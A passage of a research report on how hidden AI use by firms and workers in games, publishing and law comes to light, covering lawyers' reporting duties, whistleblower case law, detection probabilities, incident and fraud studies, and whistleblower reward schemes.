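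Some clients hire a firm on terms that prohibit AI outright. If the firm uses it anyway and checks the output, the client may receive an accurate document and never suspect the breach. Associates are more likely than the publishing staff who spoke to WIRED to recognise the breach, because firms often give them the client's instructions when they join a case.

| Breach | What the client can see | Who inside may know | Records that could prove it |
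|---|---|---|---|
| Charging for hours that AI saved | The hours on the bill | Whoever did the work or edited the time entries | Drafting history and AI logs |
| Putting client secrets into a public chatbot | Usually nothing | The user, and sometimes IT staff | Browser logs and the account's chat history |
| Using AI despite the client's ban | The finished document | The user and close colleagues | AI logs and internal emails |

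### The duty to report and the duty to keep quiet

Lawyers sometimes have to report a breach, while game writers and marketing assistants can usually choose whether to. The ABA's Model Rule 8.3 requires lawyers to report another lawyer's violation to the professional authorities if they actually know of it, not just suspect it. The violation must also raise a substantial question about the other lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. Deliberately charging for hours nobody worked would almost certainly qualify, but carelessly pasting text into a chatbot once might not.

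The rule binds only lawyers. The Utah clerk was unlicensed, and so are most paralegals, billing staff and IT workers, who may have the best evidence of false hours or leaked secrets. Other rules cover these workers indirectly. Model Rule 5.1 requires a firm's partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the professional rules, and Rule 5.3 requires similar efforts for non-lawyers, including outside contractors. The ABA expects managers to set clear policies on AI, train people to follow them and monitor whether they do.

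A supervisor is also responsible for a subordinate's misconduct if the supervisor learns of it in time to prevent or limit the harm and does nothing. So if a paralegal emails a partner that an associate is billing six hours for 90-minute drafts, the partner can no longer claim ignorance and has to act. The Utah lawyers had received no such report.

Confidentiality limits where the report can go next. Model Rule 1.6 covers all information relating to the representation of a client, not just secrets, and would normally include the bill and the drafts behind it. Rule 8.3 does not require a lawyer to report anything that Rule 1.6 protects. An associate who discovers inflated hours may have no duty to report them, and no permission to do so unless the client consents or an exception applies. The associate can seek legal advice about what the rules require. Confidentiality does not prevent the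 client from hearing about its own bill, and the client can then complain, withhold payment or allow a report to the authorities.

Going to the press is much riskier for a lawyer. Publishing workers could describe their employers' AI tools to WIRED anonymously, but a lawyer who showed a reporter a client's bill would probably break both the profession's rules and the firm's. A lawyer could describe the practice without identifying a client, but then nobody could check whether any particular bill was false.

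### What happened to lawyers who complained

A lawyer who reports a colleague may lose their job, and courts have disagreed about whether such a lawyer can sue. In Wieder v. Skala (1992), the associate Howard Wieder alleged that his New York firm had dismissed him for insisting that it report another associate. That associate had neglected the legal work on Wieder's purchase of an apartment and lied to him about it.

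New York generally lets employers dismiss workers without giving a reason, and its highest court declined to create a new claim for abusive dismissal. But the court let Wieder sue for breach of contract. It reasoned that when a firm hires someone to practise law, both sides implicitly agree to follow the profession's rules, and those rules required Wieder to report the misconduct. A firm that punished him for insisting on reporting it would break that agreement.

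In Jacobson v. Knepper & Moga (1998), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by an associate. Alan Jacobson alleged that his firm was suing debtors in the wrong courts, in violation of consumer law, and had dismissed him after he complained to a partner. The court held that he could not sue for retaliatory discharge, because lawyers' professional duties already protected the public adequately. This assumes that lawyers will do their duty even if they lose their jobs for it. Illinois does enforce the duty to report misconduct, and in 1988 the same court suspended the lawyer James Himmel for a year because he had not reported another lawyer who had taken a client's money.

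An associate in New York who insisted that the firm report a partner for billing invented hours would have a good argument under Wieder. The argument would be weaker for a paralegal, because Rule 8.3 does not require paralegals to report anything, and for an associate who complained about AI use too minor for the rule to cover. In Illinois, an associate could not bring the kind of claim Jacobson brought, but a paralegal might be able to, because the court based its decision on duties that only lawyers have. General whistleblower statutes may help either the associate or the paralegal.

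The closest precedent for a dispute over AI billing may be Bohatch v. Butler & Binion (1998). Colette Bohatch, a partner, told her firm's management that she believed a colleague was overcharging a client, the oil company Pennzoil. The firm investigated, and Pennzoil concluded that the bills were reasonable. The firm later expelled her. The Texas Supreme Court held that her partners had no duty to keep her on, even if she had reported in good faith. AI makes it easier to wrongly suspect a colleague of overbilling, because someone may see a draft finished in ten minutes but not the five hours of checking that follow.

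### Why no insider case is known

No publicly known case appears to have begun with a law-firm insider exposing hidden AI use. This could mean such use is rare. The ABA published its billing guidance only in 2024, some clients have negotiated lower fees in return for allowing AI, and lawyers who bill falsely risk their careers. Disciplinary cases also take years, so a report made in 2025 might not have produced a public decision yet.

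Lawyers padded their hours long before AI, and AI has made padding easier to do and harder to spot. Some firms have probably billed for time that a chatbot saved. A report of this may never become public, because most states keep complaints against lawyers confidential unless they lead to formal charges, and a firm that discovers a false bill can refund the client without telling anyone else.

The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that firms are billing honestly. Partners may be correcting bills after associates complain, in which case insiders are already enforcing the rule, but privately, so nobody can count the corrections. If associates are keeping quiet, it is hard to see who else would enforce it.

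## How large a share of detection comes from insiders

Opposing lawyers and judges found most of the invented court cases, while staff supplied most of what the public knows about publishers' AI use. But counting who reported a breach first does not show how far enforcement depends on insiders, because it leaves out who supplied the proof and whether the breach would have come out anyway.

The press often calls Sherron Watkins, an executive at the energy company Enron, the whistleblower in the company's fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, instead credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because the scandal was already coming to light when Watkins disclosed what she knew. She supplied evidence, but the fraud would probably have come out without her.

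Detection depends on an insider only if the breach would not otherwise have come out. Suppose a writer tells a store that a chatbot's reply was left in a game, and players find the same reply on release day. The writer reported it first, but the store would have learned of it anyway.

### A formula for two detection channels

Let p_out be the probability that outsiders detect a breach, and p_in the probability that an insider reports it. Suppose the two channels are independent, so that whether outsiders notice a breach has no bearing on whether an insider reports it. The breach then stays hidden only if both channels fail, and the chance of detection is

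1 − (1 − p_out)(1 − p_in).

Without insiders, the chance of detecting a breach would be p_out. Insiders add p_in(1 − p_out), the chance that an insider reports a breach that outsiders miss.

In two invented cases, insiders report 10% of breaches. In the first, outsiders catch 20%, perhaps because studios leave unedited chatbot text in their games. Together they catch 28%, of which insiders add 8 points. In the second, outsiders catch only 2%, as might happen when firms bill for hours that a chatbot saved. Together they catch 11.8%, of which insiders add 9.8 points, or about five-sixths. Insiders are equally willing to report in both cases, but enforcement depends on them far more when outsiders can see little.

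A rule can be poorly enforced even when insiders account for most detection. When outsiders catch 2% of breaches, about 88% stay hidden. If insiders reported just 1% of breaches and outsiders caught 0.2%, insiders would still account for five-sixths of detection, but only about 1.2% of breaches would come to light.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a lab keeps a powerful system for internal use. Regulators can learn about a released system from users, researchers and competitors. With an internal system, the lab could break a registration rule for years, and regulators might never find out unless a whistleblower came forward. Here p_out is close to zero, so almost all detection depends on insiders, however few of them report.

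### When the channels are not independent

The formula needs adjusting if outsiders and insiders tend to catch the same breaches, or tend to catch different ones. In general, the chance of detection is p_out + p_in minus the share of breaches that both would catch. The table shows how this overlap affects the chance of detection, again using invented figures and assuming insiders report 10% of breaches.

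| Outsiders catch | Overlap between the channels | Total detected | Added by insiders | Insiders' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 30% | 10 points | 33% |
| 20% | Independent | 28% | 8 points | 29% |
| 20% | As large as possible | 20% | 0 points | 0% |
| 2% | None | 12% | 10 points | 83% |
| 2% | Independent | 11.8% | 9.8 points | 83% |
| 2% | As large as possible | 10% | 8 points | 80% |

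If outsiders catch 20% of breaches, insiders could account for between none and a third of detection, depending on how many breaches both groups catch. If outsiders catch only 2%, this overlap hardly matters because insiders have so little to duplicate. The argument that detection depends on insiders is therefore strongest for breaches that leave almost no trace.

The breaches that insiders catch could overlap a lot or a little with those that players catch. A careless studio may leave chatbot replies in its game and let the whole team see where they came from, so that players and staff catch the same breaches. A studio that pays five editors to polish a chatbot's script removes the traces from the game, but the editors know about the chatbot, so insiders would mostly catch what players miss.

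Sometimes detection requires both an insider's report and a technical test. For example, a designer might tell a reporter which novel has an AI-generated cover, and the reporter might confirm it by finding the AI provider's mark in the image. The reporter would not have known which of a thousand covers to test without the tip, and the publisher could have dismissed the designer's word alone. Since the breach would have stayed hidden if either had been missing, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

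### The study of 480 AI incidents

Nobody has measured p_in or p_out for AI disclosure rules, because that would require knowing how many breaches there are. The available figures cover only problems that were discovered. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. They found that internal monitoring detected 24 of them, or 5%. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings.

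This doesn't mean that insiders account for 5% of detection, because internal monitoring is a firm's own checking of its AI system. A bank might notice from its weekly statistics that its lending software had started to reject far more applicants from one district. The bank wants to know this, and the staff who tell managers are doing their jobs. By contrast, an insider who reports an undisclosed deployment usually reveals something that managers already know. For example, a producer who ticked the box for a studio's false "no AI" answer doesn't need a monitoring system to find out that it's false. Shadow AI is an exception, since a firm might discover it by checking which websites its staff visit.

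Staff may have first reported some of the other 456 incidents, but they are not one of the categories. If a nurse told a newspaper that her hospital's diagnostic software was missing tumours, the incident could count as detected by a journalist, under "users" because she uses the software at work, or under "legal proceedings" if she sued. Mumtaz and colleagues do not say how many of the 456 incidents staff first reported, so it could be very few or a great many.

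Dyck and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of fraud by crediting the media only when an article did not attribute the discovery to anyone else. If a reporter cited an anonymous employee, the researchers credited the employee. Applying the same rule to the 456 incidents would give a much better estimate of how many staff revealed.

The choice of incidents also makes the study a poor guide to undisclosed AI use. Mumtaz and colleagues began with 1,365 records and kept the 1,123 that dated from 2020 or later and concerned the governance of AI systems already in use. They removed cases of malicious misuse and misinformation, which left 568. They then removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases of limited relevance, probably including some of the disputes most like those in publishing. A blurb secretly written with AI might never have entered the database, because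 it is hard to say whom it harmed.

Software coded the incidents by searching the news reports and database fields for evidence that firms had followed certain rules, such as the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems monitor them after release. It rated firms as having at least partly met this requirement in 87.5% of the incidents found by internal monitoring and 5.3% of the others. But it based this rating partly on how the incident was detected, so a large gap was almost guaranteed. Mumtaz and colleagues leave checking the coding against experts' judgments to future research. They also point out that the database probably misses problems that firms found and fixed quietly, which would make the 5% share too low even as a measure of internal monitoring.

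Databases built from news reports have wider biases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that these databases capture only a fraction of the harm AI causes and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widely spread ones. A rise in recorded incidents could reflect more harm per use, more people using AI, or more attention from journalists. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 0.1% to more than 10%. By that standard, the range for the share of hidden AI use that insiders report is probably too wide to give an estimate.

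*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies that provided or deployed the AI had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in these filings. The filings are meant for investors, so a company may have told its customers about an incident without mentioning it there. Still, the figure suggests that someone other than management, either an employee or an outsider, usually has to report an incident for it to come to light.

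### Who detects fraud

Researchers have studied fraud detection for much longer than the detection of undisclosed AI use. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the detection of 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Another 14% were anonymous, and some of those probably came from employees too.

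Multiplying 43% by 55% suggests that employees' tips exposed about 24% of the frauds. This is a substantial share, but most of the frauds were discovered in other ways. Each investigator described only the largest case they had completed since January 2024, so the survey provides little evidence about small or unsolved frauds.

The bigger problem with the comparison is that ACFE counts only frauds committed against an organisation by the people who work for it, such as a clerk inventing invoices. The employer is the victim, so it has good reason to welcome a tip. When people reported in person instead of through a hotline or other formal channel, they most often told their direct supervisor. At a studio that is hiding its AI use, that supervisor may have filled in the false form. The figures are therefore a better guide to shadow AI, where workers hide their AI use from the firm, than to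 firms that hide it from customers.

Dyck and colleagues studied frauds that companies themselves allegedly committed, which are closer to undisclosed AI use. They looked at 216 cases between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who had first brought it to light. Nearly all of these cases ended in settlements without any admission, so they remain allegations. The company's own management or board revealed 64 of them. The other 152 came from the following sources:

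| Who first revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Media | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and government agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

Employees were the largest group of detectors, but they revealed only 12% of all 216 frauds. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that this figure may be too low, because an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the other detectors. The figure could also overstate how much detection depends on employees, because an analyst or a reporter might have found some of the same frauds a few months later.

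None of these counts includes fraud that nobody discovered. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, gave economists a way to estimate how much there was. After the scandal, Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, and investors and journalists examined them closely. Before it, they had looked no more dishonest than other companies. If they committed fraud at the same rate as others, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, the share of fraud that normally comes to light is

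(rate of fraud discovered at other companies) ÷ (rate discovered at Andersen's former clients).

The best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The scrutiny probably missed some fraud, so the true share is likely lower.

Together, these results imply that if large companies commit 100 frauds, about 33 come to light, and employees are the first to reveal about 4 of them. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different samples and definitions of fraud. But it shows how employees can be the most important outside check on management even though most wrongdoing stays hidden.

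### How far fraud resembles hidden AI use

Employees learn about both fraud and hidden AI use through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for them. Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information made a potential detector about 15 percentage points more likely to reveal a fraud. The effect disappeared when they gave more weight to the biggest frauds, presumably because outsiders will pay to investigate when enough money is at stake. Exposing hidden AI use in a novel's blurb or a small game is worth little to an investigator, so inside knowledge should matter more in such cases.

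Large companies also attract people whose job involves examining their finances. Short-sellers, analysts and auditors revealed 59 of the 152 frauds exposed by someone other than management. If those 59 had stayed hidden, employees' share of the exposed frauds would have risen from 17% to 28%, even with no more employees coming forward. A small publisher or game studio is closer to that situation, since hardly anyone makes a living by checking whether its editors read what a chatbot wrote. In litigation, however, opposing lawyers can earn fees for exposing fake citations. Compulsory checks, like New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, would also reduce dependence on insiders.

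Financial fraud often becomes harder to hide over time. Most of the 64 frauds that management or the board revealed came out after a change of managers or a financial crisis. A company that invents profits may eventually run out of cash, but a publisher that secretly uses a chatbot to write its blurbs saves money and can continue indefinitely. Undisclosed AI use is therefore less likely than financial fraud to come out if nobody reports it.

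Other differences make employees less likely to report hidden AI use than fraud. Most people know that inventing profits is wrong, but staff may not know which AI uses a contract restricts. A company with $750 million in assets also has far more potential witnesses than a small studio. Financial rewards also encourage reporting, but a games store pays nothing to a writer who reports a false disclosure form. In US healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim part of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

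When the finished product shows no trace of hidden AI use, insiders probably account for a larger share of detected cases than they do for corporate fraud. But fewer cases are probably detected overall, because outsiders have less reason to look for hidden AI use and insiders have less reason to report it.

### The cases by first detector

The table sorts the main cases from games, publishing and law by who first brought the AI use to the attention of the public or a court. It includes AI use that may not have broken any disclosure rule.

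| First detector | Games | Publishing | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former staff | Activision's use of image generators; Rideshare "Stimulator"; Warhorse's alleged translation plans | AI use at HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster, Hachette and Macmillan | None known |
| Players or readers | The Alters; Clair Obscur; the Santa picture in Call of Duty | Shy Girl; The Future of Truth | None |
| Opponents or the court | None | None | Garner v. Kadince; Lacey v. State Farm; Noland v. Land of the Free; Sullivan & Cromwell |
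| The firm or its supplier | Capcom | None | None |
| Unclear | None | Thélyson Orélien's novel | Cozen O'Connor |

Such a list is not a sample, and a percentage calculated from it would be meaningless. It leaves out breaches that nobody detected and those that firms quietly corrected after an employee complained. It also favours disputes involving a named person, since a former lead writer arguing with a chief executive is a better news story than an anonymous email to a store. Beri and Baker had the same problem with their famous whistleblowers, only 13% of whom had sought anonymity. They suspect that the true share who seek anonymity is higher and that the press prefers cases with a named whistleblower.

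The table also does not show whether the AI use would have been discovered without the insiders. Players would probably have noticed the endless AI passengers in Rideshare "Stimulator" after its release, so Stella Sacco's post may only have brought that discovery forward. But without the publishing staff who spoke to WIRED, authors and agents would have had little more than suspicions.

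## Why insiders report or stay silent

More than two dozen publishing workers told WIRED about their employers' use of AI, but many of their colleagues must have known about it too and said nothing in public. An insider has to weigh what a report might achieve against what it might cost. Let *V* be how much the insider values stopping the conduct, *R* any reward for a successful report, and *a* the probability that the report succeeds. Let *p* be the probability of retaliation and *C* its cost. Someone who weighed only these things would report if

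*a*(*V* + *R*) > *pC*.

Suppose the freelance writer in the invented case would give up $2,000 to see the studio correct its false "no AI" answer, and thinks there is an even chance that the store will act. Without a reward, reporting is worth $1,000 to her. But she also sees a 20% chance that the studio will work out who told the store and cost her $30,000 in future work, an expected loss of $6,000, so she stays silent. If reporting anonymously cut the chance of retaliation to 3%, her expected loss would fall to $900 and she would report, even without a reward.

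Few people make this calculation explicitly, and some will report out of conscience or anger whatever the consequences. The formula still helps explain why staff at deployers may keep quiet. The GamesIndustry.biz survey showed that many of them care about disclosure, but they may not care enough to risk their careers, especially as a secretly AI-written script does much less harm than a faulty aircraft. They may also doubt that a report will succeed, since Valve's guide names no penalty for a false answer about AI.

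A breach is more likely to be reported when more people know about it, but perhaps by less than one would expect. If ten people know and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. But each of them may wait for someone else to report it, because everyone who dislikes the practice benefits from a report, while only the person who makes it risks retaliation.

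### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker published their study in March 2026 to help governments design an office for AI whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%) were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

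Filling in the 58 fields for each case typically took between 90 minutes and three hours, using interviews, press reports and academic work. Where the sources did not settle a question, the answer is given as a range. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the share is between 57% and 67%.

| What the study found | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
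| Had a moral motive | 87% | 100% |
| Had a grudge | 33% | 63% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | 43% | 83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40% | 83% |
| Faced social pressure not to report | 47% | 77% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57% | 67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20% | 30% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43% | 57% |

Many whistleblowers had more than one motive. Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case, but inferring motives from published sources still takes a lot of judgement. At least four whistleblowers received death threats. Reporting helped the careers of a minority (17–30%).

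Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and at least 77% first reported while still employed there. Only four sought anonymity. All four obtained it, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it.

The figure for financial motives is weak evidence of what rewards could do, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Money may have been the sole motive for only one of them, Harry Markopolos. Beri and Baker also had the impression that many whistleblowers were too distressed to make good decisions. They cite a study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies, in which half had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia. They give this distress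 as one reason to offer people advice before they report.

The study cannot show how many people stayed silent, because everyone in it reported and became well known for doing so. It also cannot show how often fear prevents a report, since these people were afraid and reported anyway. Beri and Baker gathered some information on colleagues who kept quiet, but found it too sparse and imprecise to release. More than half of the cases involved organisations with over 10,000 employees, and the most recent dates from 2020, before chatbots were common at work. These well-known cases may be a poor guide to what would happen to a freelance translator who reported undisclosed AI use.

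Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. They are thinking mainly of laws and treaties on powerful AI, so some recommendations would help staff at a studio or publisher more than others would.

| Recommendation | What it would do for a deployer's staff |
|---|---|
| Pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty | Little, if the penalty is small or there is none |
| Set penalties high enough to cancel out the gain from breaking the law | Make rewards larger, but only under rules that carry fines |
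| Forbid retaliation, ideally with proactive enforcement | Help employees more than freelancers, whom a studio can simply stop hiring |
| Offer witness protection where there are threats of violence | Almost nothing |
| Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or online | Lower the risk, except where only a few people know |
| Protect whistleblowers' identities with good cybersecurity | Make a promise of anonymity more believable |
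| Give the office enough staff and money to process tips | Reduce the doubt that anyone will act |
| Publicise the office through press releases and compulsory training | Help staff recognise a breach |
| Build trust, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders | Encourage people who would otherwise expect a tip to disappear |
| Advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report | Help staff who have not seen the contract or disclosure form |

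The last recommendation may be the most useful for deployers, because staff often do not know what their firm has promised, and asking a manager could reveal that they are thinking of reporting.

### Staff who hide their own AI use

An insider may also have their own AI use to hide. Estimates of how common this is vary widely. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, gives figures from Deloitte, Microsoft and the data security firm Cyberhaven. *Why your employees are lying about using AI* (Redelinghuys, 2026) quotes a 2025 figure from the accounting firm KPMG. The highest figures come from Microsoft and from a survey reported in June in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026).

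| Measured by | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | UK workers who have used an AI tool their employer bans or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Deloitte | UK workers who use unsanctioned AI tools | Nearly 25% |
| Cyberhaven | Employees who reached AI tools through personal accounts | About 33% |
| KPMG | Employees who hide their AI use and present the output as their own work | 57% |
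| Survey reported by Udinmwen | Office workers who secretly use banned AI tools | 66% |
| Microsoft | Unauthorised AI use | 71% |

Much of the variation probably comes from what each survey counted. An employee whose firm allows ChatGPT, but who lets a manager believe she wrote a memo unaided, counts toward KPMG's 57% but not Deloitte's 10%. Other employees may use tools that their firm has never approved but would not mind, which could explain why Deloitte has one figure of almost 10% and another of nearly 25%.

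The makeup of the sample also matters. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 people and found that 63% had used AI at work, so a tenth of all workers is about 16% of those who use AI. Office workers are more likely than cleaners or bus drivers to have the opportunity. Cyberhaven tracks how data moves at hundreds of companies, so its figure does not depend on people's honesty, but companies that pay for such tracking may not be typical. Cyberhaven also sells data security, and Redelinghuys works for the technology company TrendAI, so both have an interest in the problem looking large.

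KPMG's figure covers people who pass off AI output as their own, which can include people using approved tools, so Deloitte's lower figure is a better guide to how many people have broken their employer's rules. Even if that figure is right, a team of ten would include about one such person on average.

An insider who has used AI takes an extra risk by reporting the firm, because an investigation into who used AI may turn up their own chatbot account. According to Claims Journal, Gloucestershire Police in England dismissed a member of staff who had broken its AI rules and used personal accounts to get around blocked websites. In another British case, an employer told an employment tribunal that it had dismissed a man for relying on AI-generated writing. He says it dismissed him for raising concerns about how it handled data. The tribunal was still hearing the case in September 2026, so neither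 version has been proved, but the dispute shows how an employer could use a worker's AI use against them.

Shadow AI may also change what people think is worth reporting. A copywriter who quietly uses a chatbot every day may see nothing wrong when the marketing department does the same. Redelinghuys suggests that workers hide AI use largely because admitting it could make them look less competent. If so, a firm that didn't penalize staff for admitting they use AI would learn more about what it needs to disclose, and potential whistleblowers would have less to fear.

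### Fear of replacement

Deloitte found that 63% of workers worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. A writer who expects a chatbot to replace her has a personal reason to expose her studio's use of it, and once she has lost her job, the studio has fewer ways to punish her. But a worker who still hopes to keep her job through the next round of layoffs may not want to draw attention to herself.

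A motive like this also gives the firm an easy reply. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2019) notes that employers accused of retaliation often describe the whistleblower as disgruntled or bad at the job. Saber's chief executive answered Stella Sacco similarly, saying that someone more talented had replaced her.

Insiders with a grudge can still make true accusations. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had a grudge, and most of the sample made reports that had some success. But a grudge makes an accusation harder to believe when it rests on one person's memory rather than on documents such as the Activision emails. Workers who fear replacement may therefore need documents more than other insiders do, though copying them can breach a confidentiality agreement. Katyal counts Christopher Wylie among the few technology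 whistleblowers who have risked being sued for breaking such an agreement.

### Freelancers and small industries

A freelancer who reports a firm may lose several clients, whereas an employee may lose only one job. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year, $15,000 from each of four game studios. If one studio drops her for reporting it, she loses a quarter of her income, and if its producer warns the other three, she could lose the rest. In a field where people find work through recommendations, she could lose work even if the producer only stops recommending her.

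Spagnolo and Nyreröd list demotion, dismissal and blacklisting from an industry among the usual consequences of whistleblowing, and add that courts often struggle to establish that a report caused the harm that followed. This must be especially hard to show for freelancers, who may notice only that clients have stopped emailing, without the decision and date that a dismissed employee can point to.

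They also argue that confidentiality usually fails to protect whistleblowers, because few people know about the wrongdoing and most whistleblowers have already complained internally. If only a studio's producer and one freelancer know about a chatbot, the producer will know who told the store. HarperCollins had made dozens of staff serve as "AI Champions", so a description of their meetings could have come from any of them. A publisher's staff can therefore speak anonymously at much less risk than a small studio's freelancers, even with the same promise of confidentiality.

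These conditions may also affect which breaches come to light. If a small studio polishes its AI dialogue carefully, outsiders cannot detect it, and insiders who report it are easy to identify because there are so few of them. Insiders at a large publisher are safer, and WIRED found more than two dozen who would talk. The public may know about AI use at large publishers partly because insiders there can talk more safely, not because these publishers hide more than small studios do.

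### Paying people to report

A reward could offset some of these costs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known scheme. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency pays people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC can raise the percentage if the person also reported internally, and lower it if they delayed or took part in the wrongdoing. In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for taking part.

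The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), an article from a law firm that represents whistleblowers. This was up from $60 million the year before. Payments were higher in 2024 ($255 million) and 2023 ($600 million), according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. By the end of fiscal 2023 the scheme had paid almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Adding the three years since brings the total to roughly $2.4 billion and 550 awards.

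Most SEC whistleblower award money goes to very few people. Partway through the 2026 fiscal year, three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded so far, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*. Most tips earn nothing. In fiscal 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 48 people. Those awards were mostly for tips from earlier years, so these figures don't give the exact odds of receiving an award, but the odds are clearly low.

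There is good evidence that rewards increase reporting. Employees reveal a larger share of frauds in US healthcare than in other industries, which suggests that rewards matter, but healthcare also differs in many other ways. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a better test, using appeal-court decisions that increased the financial incentives to sue under the False Claims Act. The Act lets people sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. A larger share also ended in a settlement.

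Rewards may also deter wrongdoing. Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe research in which firms became 5% to 9% less likely to commit fraud once a state's false claims law applied to them. In Israel, tax collections rose in high-risk sectors after the government launched a hotline that offered rewards in 2013, although it paid only two rewards that year. A large media campaign accompanied the launch, so publicity may have mattered more than the rewards.

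These studies concern fraud and tax, where the harm is easy to state in money. In an experiment that Spagnolo and Nyreröd also describe, rewards had a stronger effect when the public could see the harm from the misconduct. The harm from a blurb written by a chatbot without a label is hard to see, so the same reward might persuade fewer people to report it.

### Why the SEC's model is hard to copy

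A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is small when the penalty is small. The lawyer in Noland v. Land of the Free had to pay a $10,000 fine for his invented citations. A paralegal who had reported him would have received at most $3,000 on the SEC's percentages, and nothing under its actual rules, because the fine was far below $1 million. For the writer in the hypothetical case, a 50% chance of $3,000 would raise the value of reporting by $1,500, leaving it $3,500 below her expected loss. She would need a reward of more than $10,000, which at 30% would require a fine of more than about $33,000.

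In her case there would be no fine. The store can remove the game for a false answer, but removal produces no money to share. A breach of contract may lead to damages, but these go to the other party. An author who learns from a publisher's employee that AI designed the cover could share any damages with that employee but has no duty to.

The EU's AI Act is the main exception, because its fines can reach €15 million or more. A reward of 30 per cent of €15 million would be €4.5 million, enough to make up for losing most careers in publishing. But a local news site that failed to label a summary of a council meeting would presumably be fined a tiny fraction of €15 million. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, also found European authorities much less enthusiastic about rewards than American ones.

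Some governments have tried smaller payments. When Spagnolo and Nyreröd reviewed rewards for reporting price-fixing in 2019, Hungary offered 1% of the fine and Britain capped rewards at £100,000. They thought it highly unlikely that such small sums would increase reporting, given what whistleblowers stand to lose, although the schemes had produced too little data to test this. A few thousand dollars might still persuade someone who had already left the industry. A store could offer a fixed bounty without waiting for a fine, but it would be paying people to accuse the studios that bring it revenue.

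The SEC's whistleblower scheme could cover hidden AI use that also broke securities law, for instance if a listed company misled investors about how it made its products. It would apply to few small studios or individual authors.

### False reports and internal channels

Critics of rewards worry that they attract false accusations. If larger rewards mainly attracted weak cases, the share of suits that the government joined should have fallen, but Dey and colleagues found that it rose. In an earlier version of the paper, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that only 30% of cases ended in a settlement, and wrote that this raised the concern that the programme was attracting many meritless allegations. The two results are compatible, since many suits can be weak even if larger rewards do not make the average suit weaker.

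Weak tips still take time to process, and two people sent the SEC 12,000 of them. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in fiscal 2025. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage to compliance as long as the office rejects them. If false tips often led to penalties, firms would expect to be penalized whether or not they obeyed the law, so they would have less reason to obey it.

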